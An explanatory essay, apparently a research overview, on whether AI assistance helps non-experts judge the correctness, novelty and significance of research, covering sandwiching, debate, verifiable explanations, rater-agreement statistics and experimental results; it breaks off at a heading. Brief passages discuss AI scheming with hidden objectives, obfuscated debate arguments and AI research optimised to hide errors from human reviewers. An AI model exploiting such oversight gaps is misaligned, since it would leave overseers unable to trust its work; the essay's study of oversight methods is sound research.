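# Does help with checking research also help with judging its importance and novelty?

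## What is being judged, and what counts as help

Editors, funders and other scientists judge whether to publish, fund, build on or ignore research that they did not do. Since the early 2020s, AI safety researchers have studied whether people can make good judgments with help when they lack the expertise to make them alone. The help usually comes from an AI system that knows more than they do but that they cannot simply trust. Most of the experiments use questions with known answers, and help can work on those. There is much less evidence on the judgments that set the direction of science, which are whether a result is new, whether it matters, and whether the question was worth working on.

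Suppose a software engineer who finished a mathematics degree ten years ago has to judge a twelve-page paper and can use an AI assistant. The paper presents an algorithm that assigns hospital patients to operating slots, and a proof that it needs about n log n steps for n patients, where the usual method needs n². The engineer has four questions to answer.

Correctness is about whether a claim, proof, calculation or experimental result is right, including whether the stated evidence supports it. For example, the assistant points out that the proof's fourth lemma fails when two patients have equal priority, and the engineer can check this by trying two such patients on paper.

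Novelty, or originality, means both whether a result or idea is new relative to existing work and how far it departs from that work. The assistant finds a 1988 paper on airport gates with what looks like the same algorithm under other names, and the engineer can compare the two theorems herself. She would have learned less if the search had found nothing, since the assistant might have missed something. If the older theorem covers only a single gate, someone still has to judge whether extending it to many gates is a routine step or a real departure.

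Significance, or importance, is how much a result matters to a field or to its users, assuming it is correct. The assistant might argue that a hospital schedules 300 patients a day, that 300² is only 90,000 steps, and that no one will notice the speed-up. The engineer can check that arithmetic. The assistant might also argue that the proof technique will lead to progress on a whole family of problems, but she would need years in the field to check that.

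The last thing to judge is direction, which is whether a line of research addresses a question worth the effort compared with the alternatives. Most of those alternatives are not in the paper. For example, cancellations might make every schedule unusable by ten in the morning, in which case the same months would have been better spent on schedules that can withstand them.

The clause "supposing that it is correct" keeps significance separate from correctness. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) applies the same condition. In that study, 45 scientists rated 2,960 individual criticisms from reviews of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, and a scientist rated a criticism's significance only after accepting it as correct. Journals' criteria are less clear. One of the six that *Nature* gives reviewers is called "originality and significance",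 but it is about whether the results are of immediate interest to many people in the field or to several disciplines, so a reviewer could answer it without considering whether the result is new. None of the six covers direction, which makes sense because the author has already done months of work by the time a manuscript reaches a journal.

An older division, from *The Republic of Science* (1962) by the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, sorts the criteria of scientific merit into plausibility, scientific value and originality. Plausibility is close to correctness but not the same. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh published experiments that seemed to show hydrogen atoms passing surprisingly large energies to a metal wire. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault with the experiments, but they did not believe them or bother to repeat them. Polanyi thought they had missed nothing by not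 doing so. A careful outsider who checked the paper step by step would presumably have passed it.

Polanyi held that scientific value combines accuracy, systematic importance and the intrinsic interest of the subject. He defined originality as the degree of surprise a discovery should arouse among scientists. He used the discovery of Neptune to distinguish surprise from importance, since he considered it extremely daring but of no great systematic importance. He also thought the criteria conflict, because judging work by its plausibility and scientific value encourages conformity, while judging it by its originality encourages dissent. He held that scientists should choose problems that are neither too hard nor too easy for them, so the right problem for one scientist may be wrong for another.

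### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and the answer key

In 2024, the alignment researcher Jan Leike proposed placing research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes crisp tasks as those with clear criteria of success and answers on which experts reliably agree, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment. Fuzzy tasks, such as working out what a paper's results imply, lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them. Whether a task is fuzzy is separate from how hard it is. A long proof is crisp but may take months to check, whereas anyone can spot a bus in a photograph, though few could write down the rule they used. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is also systematically flawed, and they include steering a body of research among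 them.

On this spectrum, the engineer's first question is crisp, and whether somebody has already published the theorem is nearly as crisp. How far the paper departs from earlier work is fuzzy, and so are significance and direction. In practice, crisp questions differ from fuzzy ones in having an answer key, a trusted record of the right answers that researchers can use to score judgments. Anyone can make an answer key for proofs by planting errors in them, but nobody has one for importance.

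The judge is the person or model that gives the verdict, and the assistant is whoever supplies the judge with evidence, criticism, arguments or a recommendation. Uplift is how much the assistance improves the judge's accuracy or, where no answer key exists, the judge's agreement with experts. To show that the assistance caused an improvement, an experimenter needs a comparison with judges who worked without it.

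Uplift alone does not show whether the judge is evaluating the papers. Suppose an unaided judge reaches the right verdict on 60 papers out of 100 and the assistant on 80. A judge who copies the assistant every time also scores 80, an uplift of 20 points that comes entirely from the assistant's accuracy. This judge shows deference, which means adopting the assistant's verdict without being able to test the reasons for it. Another judge, who keeps 76 of the assistant's 80 right verdicts and overturns 12 of its 20 wrong ones, scores 88.

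Deference can be sensible, and experts defer too. Polanyi observed that no scientist soundly understands more than a tiny part of science, and that each endorses the others' opinions at second hand. But a judge who copies the assistant doesn't catch its mistakes. An experimenter with an answer key can see this in the 20 papers the assistant got wrong, but without a key nobody knows which papers those are.

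### Sandwiching

The standard experiment on assisted judges comes from Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Cotra proposed to "sandwich" a model between people less capable than it at some task and people more capable, then find ways to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgments. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues developed the design in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). They illustrated it by asking whether non-clinicians can get reliably good medical advice from a model that has absorbed both the medical literature and a lot of nonsense.

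The non-experts may use the model however they like, but they may not consult clinicians or anything clinicians have written. They keep adjusting their approach until they are convinced that the model performs well. Experts evaluate the result only at that point. If it falls short, the researchers change the method of help and repeat the process. They hope to find a method that lets non-experts succeed at the first attempt and know that they have succeeded, because no experts will be able to evaluate the result when a model is more capable than every human.

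Bowman and colleagues also described two simplifications. Participants may only talk with the model, without retraining it, and a test with known answers may replace the experts. The non-experts can also be people who are able to do the task but lack the time. In one task, participants could have answered questions about a 5,000-word story if they had read it, but the researchers gave them only five minutes. A senior professor with forty manuscripts to read in one evening is in much the same position.

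Such an experiment measures both how much non-experts gain over working alone and how far they still fall short of experts. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) defines a method's effect by the second measure, the gap between what non-expert and expert supervision achieve. Both measures need a stable expert verdict, which may not exist for importance. One reader who commented on Cotra's post feared that sandwiching on medical advice would miss the thornier ethical problems of AI, since people hardly disagree about the standards for medical advice. The same concern seems fair for research. If two panels of experts would rank the same papers differently, a non-expert's uplift depends on which panel the experimenter invited. One precaution is to leave one expert's ratings out of the reference verdict and use them to see how well a fresh expert would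 match it.

### Forms of help

The assistant can offer the engineer quite different things:

- A critique: a list of faults, such as the lemma that fails for equal priorities.
- Two opposed arguments: one case that the paper matters and one that it does not, after which the engineer picks a side.
- Retrieved literature: the 1988 paper on airport gates, with the comparison left to the engineer.
- A recommendation: "reject", either bare or with reasons.
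- Discussion with another judge: a second engineer compares verdicts with the first, and either may revise.

These kinds of help differ in how much they give the judge to test. A bare recommendation offers nothing to test, so the engineer can only follow it or ignore it. Opposed arguments, which AI safety researchers study under the name of debate, offer a lot, but some of it will mislead because one side has to make the best case it can for a wrong answer. Bowman and colleagues consider this an advantage of debate as an experiment, because even a normally helpful model then behaves like an untrustworthy one, which gives the judges a realistic challenge. In their own study, participants just chatted with a model, and a chat can become a critique, a recommendation or an argument depending on what the person types.

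### Why the question arises now

Kim and colleagues describe a historic rise in scientific papers, accelerated by generative AI, with no comparable growth in the number of reviewers. They note that the AAAI-26 conference on AI ran AI reviewers on all 22,977 submissions to its main track. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, expect the pressure to worsen as AI agents take over more of the research. Human researchers would then resemble a funding body that evaluates the output of its grants, with a great deal to evaluate quickly. Senior experts cannot read it all, so one proposed substitute is a larger number of less expert raters with AI help. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing such help on tasks that a domain expert can supervise and a non-expert cannot, taking the expert's evaluation as the truth and measuring how much different methods help. The post *Benchmarking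 real work* (2026) addresses the same shortage of judges in AI evaluation. It treats qualitative grading by humans as one gold standard for fuzzy tasks, and proposes increasing the judges' capacity so that they can do more of it.

### Measuring agreement

Where no answer key exists, the usual evidence is how closely judges agree with experts, or experts with one another. This is weaker evidence than accuracy, because two reviewers can agree perfectly and both be wrong. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, separate reliability, the consistency of ratings, from validity, which requires comparing the ratings with an outside criterion.

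The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Its weakness is that raters who guess will sometimes agree too. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_a - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_a$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If one rater says "important" with frequency $p_1$ and the other with frequency $p_2$, then $p_e = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers often describe the values using a scale by Landis and Koch. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* lists its categories as "slight" (up to 0.20), "fair" (to 0.40), "moderate" (to 0.60), "substantial" (to 0.80) and "almost perfect" (above 0.80). Landis and Koch admitted that the cut-offs were arbitrary.

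Kappa gives odd results when nearly all items fall in one class. In the invented example below, two raters sort two batches of 100 papers each into important and not important, and disagree on eight papers in each batch.

| | Few important papers | Half of them important |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say "important" | 1 | 46 |
| Only rater A says "important" | 4 | 4 |
| Only rater B says "important" | 4 | 4 |
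| Both say "not important" | 91 | 46 |
| Percent agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Chance agreement in kappa | 0.905 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

In the first batch each rater calls 5 papers in 100 important, so chance alone would produce agreement on 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905 of the papers. The observed 0.92 is barely higher, and kappa is 0.015 / 0.095, or about 0.16. Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) report a real case in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, in which three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether they had randomised individuals or whole communities. Nearly all the trials had randomised individuals, and agreement was 84% while kappa was 0.04.

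The statistician Kilem Gwet devised AC1 to avoid the paradox. Its formula has the same form, but for two classes the chance term is $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average frequency of "important" across the two raters. This term never exceeds 0.5, and it shrinks as the classes become lopsided. In the first batch it is 0.095, which gives an AC1 of 0.91. For the clinical trials, AC1 was 0.88.

Zec and colleagues' conclusion that AC1 may always be the better choice seems too strong for judgments of importance. In the first batch, the two raters called nine papers important between them, but agreed on only one of the nine. That should trouble an editor who wants to find the important papers. The low kappa reflects this disagreement, while the high AC1 mostly reflects agreement about the papers that neither rater picked. Geijer and colleagues advise reporting more than one measure and warn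 against applying the Landis and Koch labels to AC1, because its values are not comparable with those of kappa.

The choice of agreement statistic can reverse a finding. When second scientists re-rated 908 of the criticisms in the study by Kim and colleagues, the raters agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.28 and an AC1 of 0.82. They agreed on significance 59.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.31 and an AC1 of 0.44. Agreement was therefore slightly higher on significance than on correctness by kappa, but far lower by AC1. Kim and colleagues prefer AC1 because most of the criticisms were correct, which made the classes unbalanced. They call the agreement on correctness "almost perfect", a use of such labels that Geijer and colleagues advise against. The raw percentages are not quite comparable either, because significance had three levels and correctness had two, and a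 third level gives raters more room to differ.

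## Why help with checking might or might not carry over

The engineer might have needed a week to find the flaw in the fourth lemma on her own, but she can confirm it in ten minutes once the assistant has pointed it out. When help with checking succeeds, the assistant has usually done the long search and given the judge something small to test alone, such as a quotation, a line of a proof or a counterexample. Whether the same kind of help can improve judgments of importance depends a lot on whether the assistant can give the judge something similarly small to test.

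### Advice that a judge can verify

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an AI system's explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the advice. They were trying to explain a confusing set of findings. In most experiments, seeing the system's reasons did not help people rely on its advice more wisely, contrary to what many researchers had expected, and in some it made people trust the system more even when it was wrong. Fok and Weld's standard is complementary performance, which means that the person and the system together do better than either does alone, so a person who simply copies the system cannot meet it.

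Fok and Weld list 29 experimental tasks from published studies. In 21 of them, explanations did not produce complementary performance. In three more, the human-AI pairs achieved it, but so did people who saw only a recommendation and a confidence score. The remaining five are clear successes, including the sandwiching study by Bowman and colleagues, and they are the only tasks in which the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation. Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were out, so this match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

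One of the five used mazes, where a person has to decide whether there is a way through. If the system only answers "yes", she must either trust it or solve the maze herself, but if it also highlights a path, she can trace it in a few seconds. The highlighted path can only help her confirm that there is a way through, because a path that runs into a wall does not rule out another one.

Highlighting can also fail completely. In one of their examples, a system labels a film review as positive and highlights the sentence in which the reviewer admires the special effects, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. A highlighted statement in a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm that Einstein was born in Ulm. The highlighted praise can't confirm that the review is positive, because that depends on the rest of the review. A case for a paper's importance can easily have the same defect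 if it cites genuine strengths but leaves out weaknesses that outweigh them.

A variant of the maze shows a further problem with judgments of direction. Suppose the maze has three exits and a person has to decide which is nearest. Fok and Weld conjecture that showing her the shortest path to one exit would help very little, since she would still have to search for the other two, but that showing her the shortest paths to all three would help. Similarly, someone judging whether a line of research was worth the effort needs to compare it with the alternatives, and if nobody has pursued them, the assistant has no results from them to show her.

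Fok and Weld connect their argument to older research on human groups. The psychologists Patrick Laughlin and John Adamopoulos distinguished intellective tasks, which have a demonstrably correct answer, from judgmental tasks, which call for evaluative or aesthetic judgment and have no such answer. On a mathematical puzzle, a group needs only one member with the right answer, because that member can convince the others. This requires a shared system of concepts, enough information to solve the problem, listeners who can recognise a solution, and a solver with the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. At least two of these conditions are hard to meet for a claim that a proof technique will matter in ten years. The information does not exist yet, and an outsider may not recognise a good argument for the claim.

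### Debate

A novice cannot tell whether a move recommended by a strong Go program is good, but can watch two copies of the program play the game out from there and count the score at the end. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed doing the same with arguments. Two AI agents each state an answer to a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and that agent wins while the other loses. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, honesty should be an agent's best way to win.

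Their clearest example is counting the prime numbers in a huge range. Alice states a total and a count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob picks again, and they continue until they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. For a range of about a trillion numbers, this takes 40 rounds, and the judge only has to add, subtract and test that one number.

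The same narrowing could work on a proof thousands of pages long. Alice says that a particular lemma contains the first mistake, Bob defends it, and they narrow the dispute until they disagree about one inference. The judge may be able to check that inference without knowing what its terms mean. For example, if both agents accept that every left adjoint is unique and that a certain object is a left adjoint, a person who has never heard of left adjoints can still see that the object is unique. Alice cannot keep moving her objection, because she has committed to where the first mistake is.

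To make the argument precise, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast algorithm H, meaning one whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question q. Working alone, H can answer the questions in the class that computer scientists call P. If an agent may submit a statement x for H to check, the reach grows to the class NP. If an opponent may then reply with y, the agent wins on questions of the form

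$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q,x,y) = 1$$

In words, some opening statement survives every reply. Each further round adds a layer, and with polynomially many rounds debate can answer any question in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. The result assumes perfect debaters and allows the honest side an exponential number of steps, and Irving and colleagues offer it only as an analogy. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which the honest side needs only polynomially many steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many.

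These results are about what the agents can do, but the judge still has to make the final comparison. In another example from the 2018 paper, two agents debate where the judge should go on holiday, with one proposing Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that her passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the other answers that an expedited passport takes two weeks. Debate will find the best destination if the judge can rank any two destinations once she knows the relevant facts. This is a reasonable assumption for holidays, because she is the one travelling and the best choice depends on her own preferences. It is a much bigger assumption for research. Even after two agents have told the engineer everything relevant about two theorems, she has to judge which matters more to a field she does not work in, and she cannot settle that by her own taste.

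Irving and colleagues had related doubts. A debate follows a single line of argument, since refuting one claim is enough to win, but many judgments require weighing several lines of evidence together. They suggested that one agent could summarise the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. They expected this to work perfectly when the considerations combine in a simple way, such as by addition, but were unsure about other cases. They also worried about concepts that people use well but cannot formalise, and about judges who stick to their prior beliefs. Judgments of importance seem vulnerable to all of these problems. The proposal does let an agent argue that a question has no clear answer, for instance because Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. Honest debates about importance might often end with that conclusion, which would be worth knowing but would not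 help an editor choose between two papers.

Getting good judgments from humans remains an open problem. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), makes success conditional on "good human input" and on a solution to obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that is too hard to find. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda on human supervision, assumes that the outputs people rate have a quality that is knowable at least in theory. This assumption is only partly plausible for importance, because who eventually uses a result is a matter of fact but how much each use should count is not.

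### A simple model of an assisted judge

A small model shows what a judge loses when she cannot test the advice. It is an illustration, and the numbers are invented. On a yes/no question, the assistant is right with probability *a*. The judge overturns its advice with probability *d* when the advice is wrong and with probability *f* when it is right. Her accuracy is then

$$a(1-f) + (1-a)d$$

A judge who always copies the assistant has accuracy *a*, so using her own judgment beats deference only if

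$$(1-a)d > af$$

That is, she has to correct more wrong verdicts than she spoils right ones.

| | *a* | *d* | *f* | Judge's accuracy | Accuracy of copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge can test the advice | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Judge cannot test the advice | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Judge can test the advice, better assistant | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

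The top row shows the judge from the earlier example, who scored 88 out of 100. In the middle row, the judge objects to one verdict in five and is equally likely to object to right and wrong advice. She scores four points lower than if she had accepted every verdict. But if she would have scored 50% without help, an experimenter would record an uplift of six points and might conclude that the assistance had made her a better judge.

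In the bottom row, the same able judge has a stronger assistant and would do better to copy it. Using her own judgment beats copying only if the ratio of *d* to *f* exceeds *a*/(1−*a*), which is 4 for an assistant that is right 80% of the time and 19 for one that is right 95% of the time. Her ratio is 12, which is enough for the first but not the second. Perfect verification removes this limit, so even a bad assistant is useful. Fok and Weld imagine Avery, who can classify images with 80% accuracy and gets advice that is right only 10% of the time, but with explanations that always show whether it is right. Avery accepts the good advice, classifies the other images alone and reaches 82%.

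Judgments of significance may well resemble the middle row. *d* can exceed *f* only if wrong advice looks different from right advice when the judge examines it. The judge can check whether the counterexample to the lemma works. But a capable assistant could write equally persuasive cases for and against the claim that a proof technique will open up a whole family of problems. Training may make this worse. Bowkis and colleagues argue that optimising AI research for human approval concentrates its errors among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, which lowers *d* in the model.

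A judge who cannot test the advice could still rely on the assistant's record. Fok and Weld think it is appropriate to rely on a system whenever people can expect it to do better than they would, even if it turns out to be wrong in a particular case. Someone who is right 60% of the time should follow a system that is right 99.999% of the time. But people learn how accurate a system is from cases with known answers, and there are hardly any of those for importance. So the engineer can neither test the advice nor estimate *a* well.

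### Splitting the question into parts

A judge could perhaps assess importance by answering smaller questions and combining the answers, as debate tries to do by narrowing a dispute, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this removes the hard judgments. They consider how researchers could establish that a new AI model is not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Part of that work is clear-cut, but someone also has to decide how relevant an experiment on another model, perhaps one deliberately trained to misbehave, is to the new model. That question is still unclear after the split, experts may disagree about it, and a wrong answer can invalidate any assessment that cites the experiment. Existing methods, including debate, assume that one person can answer every part clearly and correctly.

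Putting the parts back together is also difficult. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each provide evidence that a model is safe. Treating them as independent makes the risk look low, but the risk is much higher if all ten share one doubtful assumption. Arguments for importance can fail in the same way. Suppose the assistant gives the engineer three reasons why the scheduling algorithm will matter, each with an even chance of being wrong. All three will be wrong one time in eight if they are independent, but half the time if they all depend on hospitals letting software assign the slots.

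One way around the problem is to have an AI agent pick out a few key papers, so there is less to combine. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that the human reviewers would then have to trust the agent's view of which papers are most important. This approach is no use to an editor who wanted help making that judgment.

They do not reject decomposition. It helps as long as people find each part easier to judge than the whole, even if some parts stay fuzzy. They consider it an open question how often this is true of research.

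### String theory and the lay judge

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is sceptical about how much splitting up work and listening to debates can help people who start out knowing very little. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he imagines a giant team of average workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, evaluating a new piece of string theory. He thinks they would be in a poor position to judge it even if they divided the work into many subtasks and listened to AI systems debate the relevant considerations.

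This is an intuition, not an experimental result, and it conflicts somewhat with the example of the judge who checks an inference about left adjoints without knowing what they are. If Irving and colleagues are right about proofs, the workers might be able to check a derivation one disputed step at a time. It is much harder to see which single step they could check to learn whether string theorists should care about the result.

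Carlsmith is more hopeful about science in general. He separates work that aims to improve a number, such as a benchmark score, from "normal science" and from conceptual research, whose main examples are philosophy and futurism. Evaluating normal science already involves fuzzy questions, such as whether an experiment was interesting or which one would be productive to try next. Scientists have still made a great deal of progress with a lot of consensus, so fuzziness alone does not make evaluation hopeless. Carlsmith credits this success to experiments that test ideas and to formal methods such as mathematical proof.

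But on this account, research is conceptual if people cannot use experiments or formal methods when they have to evaluate it. Futurism counts as conceptual even though its predictions can eventually be checked. By the same test, an editor judging whether a new result in physics will matter is doing something closer to futurism than to physics. Science has a good record partly because later work corrects earlier judgments, and this can take a long time. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted. Physicists abandoned it only after the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Someone who has to judge new research within days, even with assistance, cannot wait for such corrections.

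Lay people can also evaluate string theory by looking at who wrote a textbook on it and how other physicists reviewed the book, which Carlsmith calls process-focused evaluation. This is deference, though it can be well founded. Extending it to an AI assistant would require showing that good performance on questions people can check carries over to questions they can't.

### The case for carrying over

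Jan Leike gave the basic reason for optimism in a 2023 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research. A judge may recognise a good research direction that she could never have thought of. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike described AI systems doing more and more of the research at Anthropic, but warned that fuzzy tasks such as applying research taste might become the bottleneck.

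Perhaps a better argument is that significance depends partly on facts an assistant can document, such as who could use a result, what it rules out and what people had already tried. In the engineer's case, the assistant had pointed out that a hospital with 300 patients a day would not notice the speed-up. Suppose it now finds that a data centre faces the same problem when assigning a million computing jobs. The usual method needs a trillion steps, while an n log n method needs about 20 million. The engineer can check the arithmetic and read the data centre's own description of its problem. She then has good reason, without deferring to anyone, to think the algorithm matters more than she had believed.

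A documented use shows that a result has at least some importance, but failing to find one does not show that it has none. A judge could therefore reasonably accept an assistant's claim that a result matters if the assistant points to a use she can confirm, and be more suspicious of a claim that it does not matter.

Verification can also be partial. Fok and Weld argue that highlighting 90% of the path through a maze would probably still help by leaving the person much less to search. In judging importance, the facts might be the highlighted part, and weighing them the part left to the person. How much this helps depends on where the difficulty lies, since a maze with all its dead ends near the exit is hardly easier with the first 90% filled in. An assistant that supplies the facts should bring outsiders closer to the experts' verdict if experts who see the same facts mostly agree, but outsiders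 will need something else if the experts still disagree.

There is some reason to expect people to agree on which work is good even when nobody knows the right answers. Carlsmith observes that analytic philosophers agree reasonably well on what counts as a novel argument or a forceful objection, though they disagree on the big questions. So people might learn to recognise good work in a field before anyone can say which of its conclusions are true.

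### Judgment calls inside crisp work

One objection to having AI systems handle the crisp parts of research while people concentrate on the fuzzy ones is that nobody can isolate the fuzzy parts, because they run through everything. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which an AI agent looks for ways to make a model misbehave. The task seems crisp, but the agent has to choose which behaviours to look for and how to build the test environment, interpret what the model did and present the results. The scheduling paper also involved judgment calls, such as counting steps instead of minutes and comparing the algorithm with the usual method, which may not be the best one.

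This seems right as a description of research, but it is weaker as an argument against helping people judge importance. If proofs and code also involve judgment calls, and people still benefit from help with those, then judgment calls alone cannot be what makes help fail. Many judgment calls also make no difference to the verdict, and an assistant can often show this by changing a choice and repeating the analysis. The engineer can ask for the comparison in minutes and see whether the new algorithm still wins. If both measures give the same answer, she does not need to know which is better.

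The reply is stronger when many small choices err in the same direction. Suppose an estimate of a method's benefit depends on a hundred choices, each of which shifts it by 1%. If the shifts are random, they will typically move it by about 10% in total. If they all push it upwards, they will nearly triple it, and a judge who varies one choice at a time will not notice. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to be prone to this kind of error because the agents share weights, training data and training processes. A short list of judgment calls for human review would offer little protection if the agent that made the calls also wrote the list.

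### Two proposed test beds

Bowkis and colleagues propose two kinds of task to test how well such help works. One applies the sandwiching design to fuzzy work. This design inherits any mistakes the experts share, which is a drawback because Bowkis and colleagues worry most about tasks on which human judgment in general is systematically flawed.

The other test bed is research that scientists completed after the AI model's training data ended. Non-experts would try to solve the same problems with the model's help, while experimenters vary the team structure and review methods to see which combinations reproduce the correct results. Carlsmith suggests a version for string theory, in which developers keep recent results out of the training data and physicists from other specialities try to reproduce them with AI systems capable of string theory. For fields without such results, Carlsmith suggests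 planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and testing whether assistance helps people find mistakes they had missed.

Completed research provides an answer that does not depend on a panel's opinion, but that answer is about what is true. A team that reproduces a theorem has not shown that it can tell whether the theorem matters. Judgment about which direction a project should take is even harder to test. Bowkis and colleagues would also like to use the logs of finished projects, including notes from research meetings, to test how well an AI agent can carry a project forward. Those notes might record that the researchers chose one approach over two others, but the experimenters would know only how the chosen approach turned out.

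## Experiments in which the right answer was known

Since 2022, researchers have tested most of these forms of help on questions with an answer key. Judges were usually more accurate with help than alone. But when the assistant was usually right, they would often have done at least as well by copying its answers. The clearest exception is an experiment that gave judges quotations to check and withheld the assistant's verdict.

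### The first experiments

In the sandwiching study by Bowman and colleagues, people who chatted with a model beat both the model alone and people without a model, on multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects and on questions about a story they had no time to read. Bowman and colleagues thought that cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* and suspect that, on the exam questions, participants simply answered what they knew and copied the model on the rest. That is enough to beat both the model and people working alone, but only while people know things that the model does not. Exam conversations that ended in a right answer averaged 4.5 turns, against 5.6 for those that ended in a wrong one, and participants did best when they did not consult the model at all. The story questions, where participants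 had little knowledge of their own to add, showed no such pattern. The evidence isn't conclusive, since harder questions could also lead to longer conversations.

Other early studies gave judges criticism written by a model. The criticism helped people notice flaws in summaries (Saunders and colleagues, 2022) and bugs in code (McAleese and colleagues, 2024). *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that such critics can also invent problems. McAleese and colleagues' model, CriticGPT, outperformed individual people, but *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that people working with it did no better than it did alone.

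Most of the early debate experiments hid information from the judge. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) let the debaters read a story that the judge could not see. Judges were more accurate with debate than with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. Khan and colleagues also found that stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because the judges agreed with them more. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker AI models as judges and found that, when nothing was hidden, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Elasky and colleagues infer that some of the earlier gains came from debaters quoting the hidden story, not from better checking. This matters for research because editors and reviewers can normally read the paper themselves.

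Broader research on people working with AI is also discouraging. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that human-AI pairs did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Pairing tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested which parts of an assistant's output help the people judging accuracy. The judges, online workers without special training in fact-checking, had to decide whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. High-quality human raters supplied the answer key. The assistant searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict with a confidence score.

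On all 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of the people was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore focused on those 280. They split a new round of workers into ten groups, showed each of nine groups a different selection from the assistant's output, and gave the tenth no help.

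The unaided group scored 69.3%. Only one selection, the search results with the quotations, produced a significant improvement, to 73.3%. Where the assistant's undisclosed verdict on a sentence was right, people with the quotations scored 79.3%, against 71.3% without help. Where it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, against 61.5%, so the evidence did not make them less accurate.

People who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts did even better when the assistant was right, at 84% to 86%. But they did significantly worse than the unaided group when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. One group saw a short form of debate, with two complete outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. This neither helped nor hurt, and Jain and colleagues think those people may have ignored the debate.

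In a later round, workers from the same pool had become better at the task, and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped them, and the full output with verdicts and confidence scores made them significantly worse. These workers were practised amateurs, not experts, but the result suggests that help which works for novices may not work for experienced reviewers.

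Jain and colleagues also let the assistant decide the cases it was confident about and a majority vote of people with the quotations decide the rest. This reached 91.3%, better than people or the assistant alone. They had chosen the confidence threshold because it gave nearly the best results on these same sentences, so the figure may be slightly too high. More importantly, they needed the answer key to find out that the assistant's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy.

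*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar on court files. Courts in the United States often rule for a debt collector because the debtor never responds, but someone must still check that the paperwork meets the law. In the study, 66 law students checked cases averaging about 55 pages against seven requirements. For each requirement, an AI assistant recommended a verdict and highlighted quotations or tables as evidence.

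Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster than students without it. The gains were largest on requirements that took a lot of searching through documents, where errors fell by up to 62%. Worledge and colleagues had designed the citations around Fok and Weld's argument about verification, so the results support that argument somewhat. However, a comparison with unaided students cannot separate the effect of the citations from that of the recommendations.

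### Judges who know that the assistant is usually right

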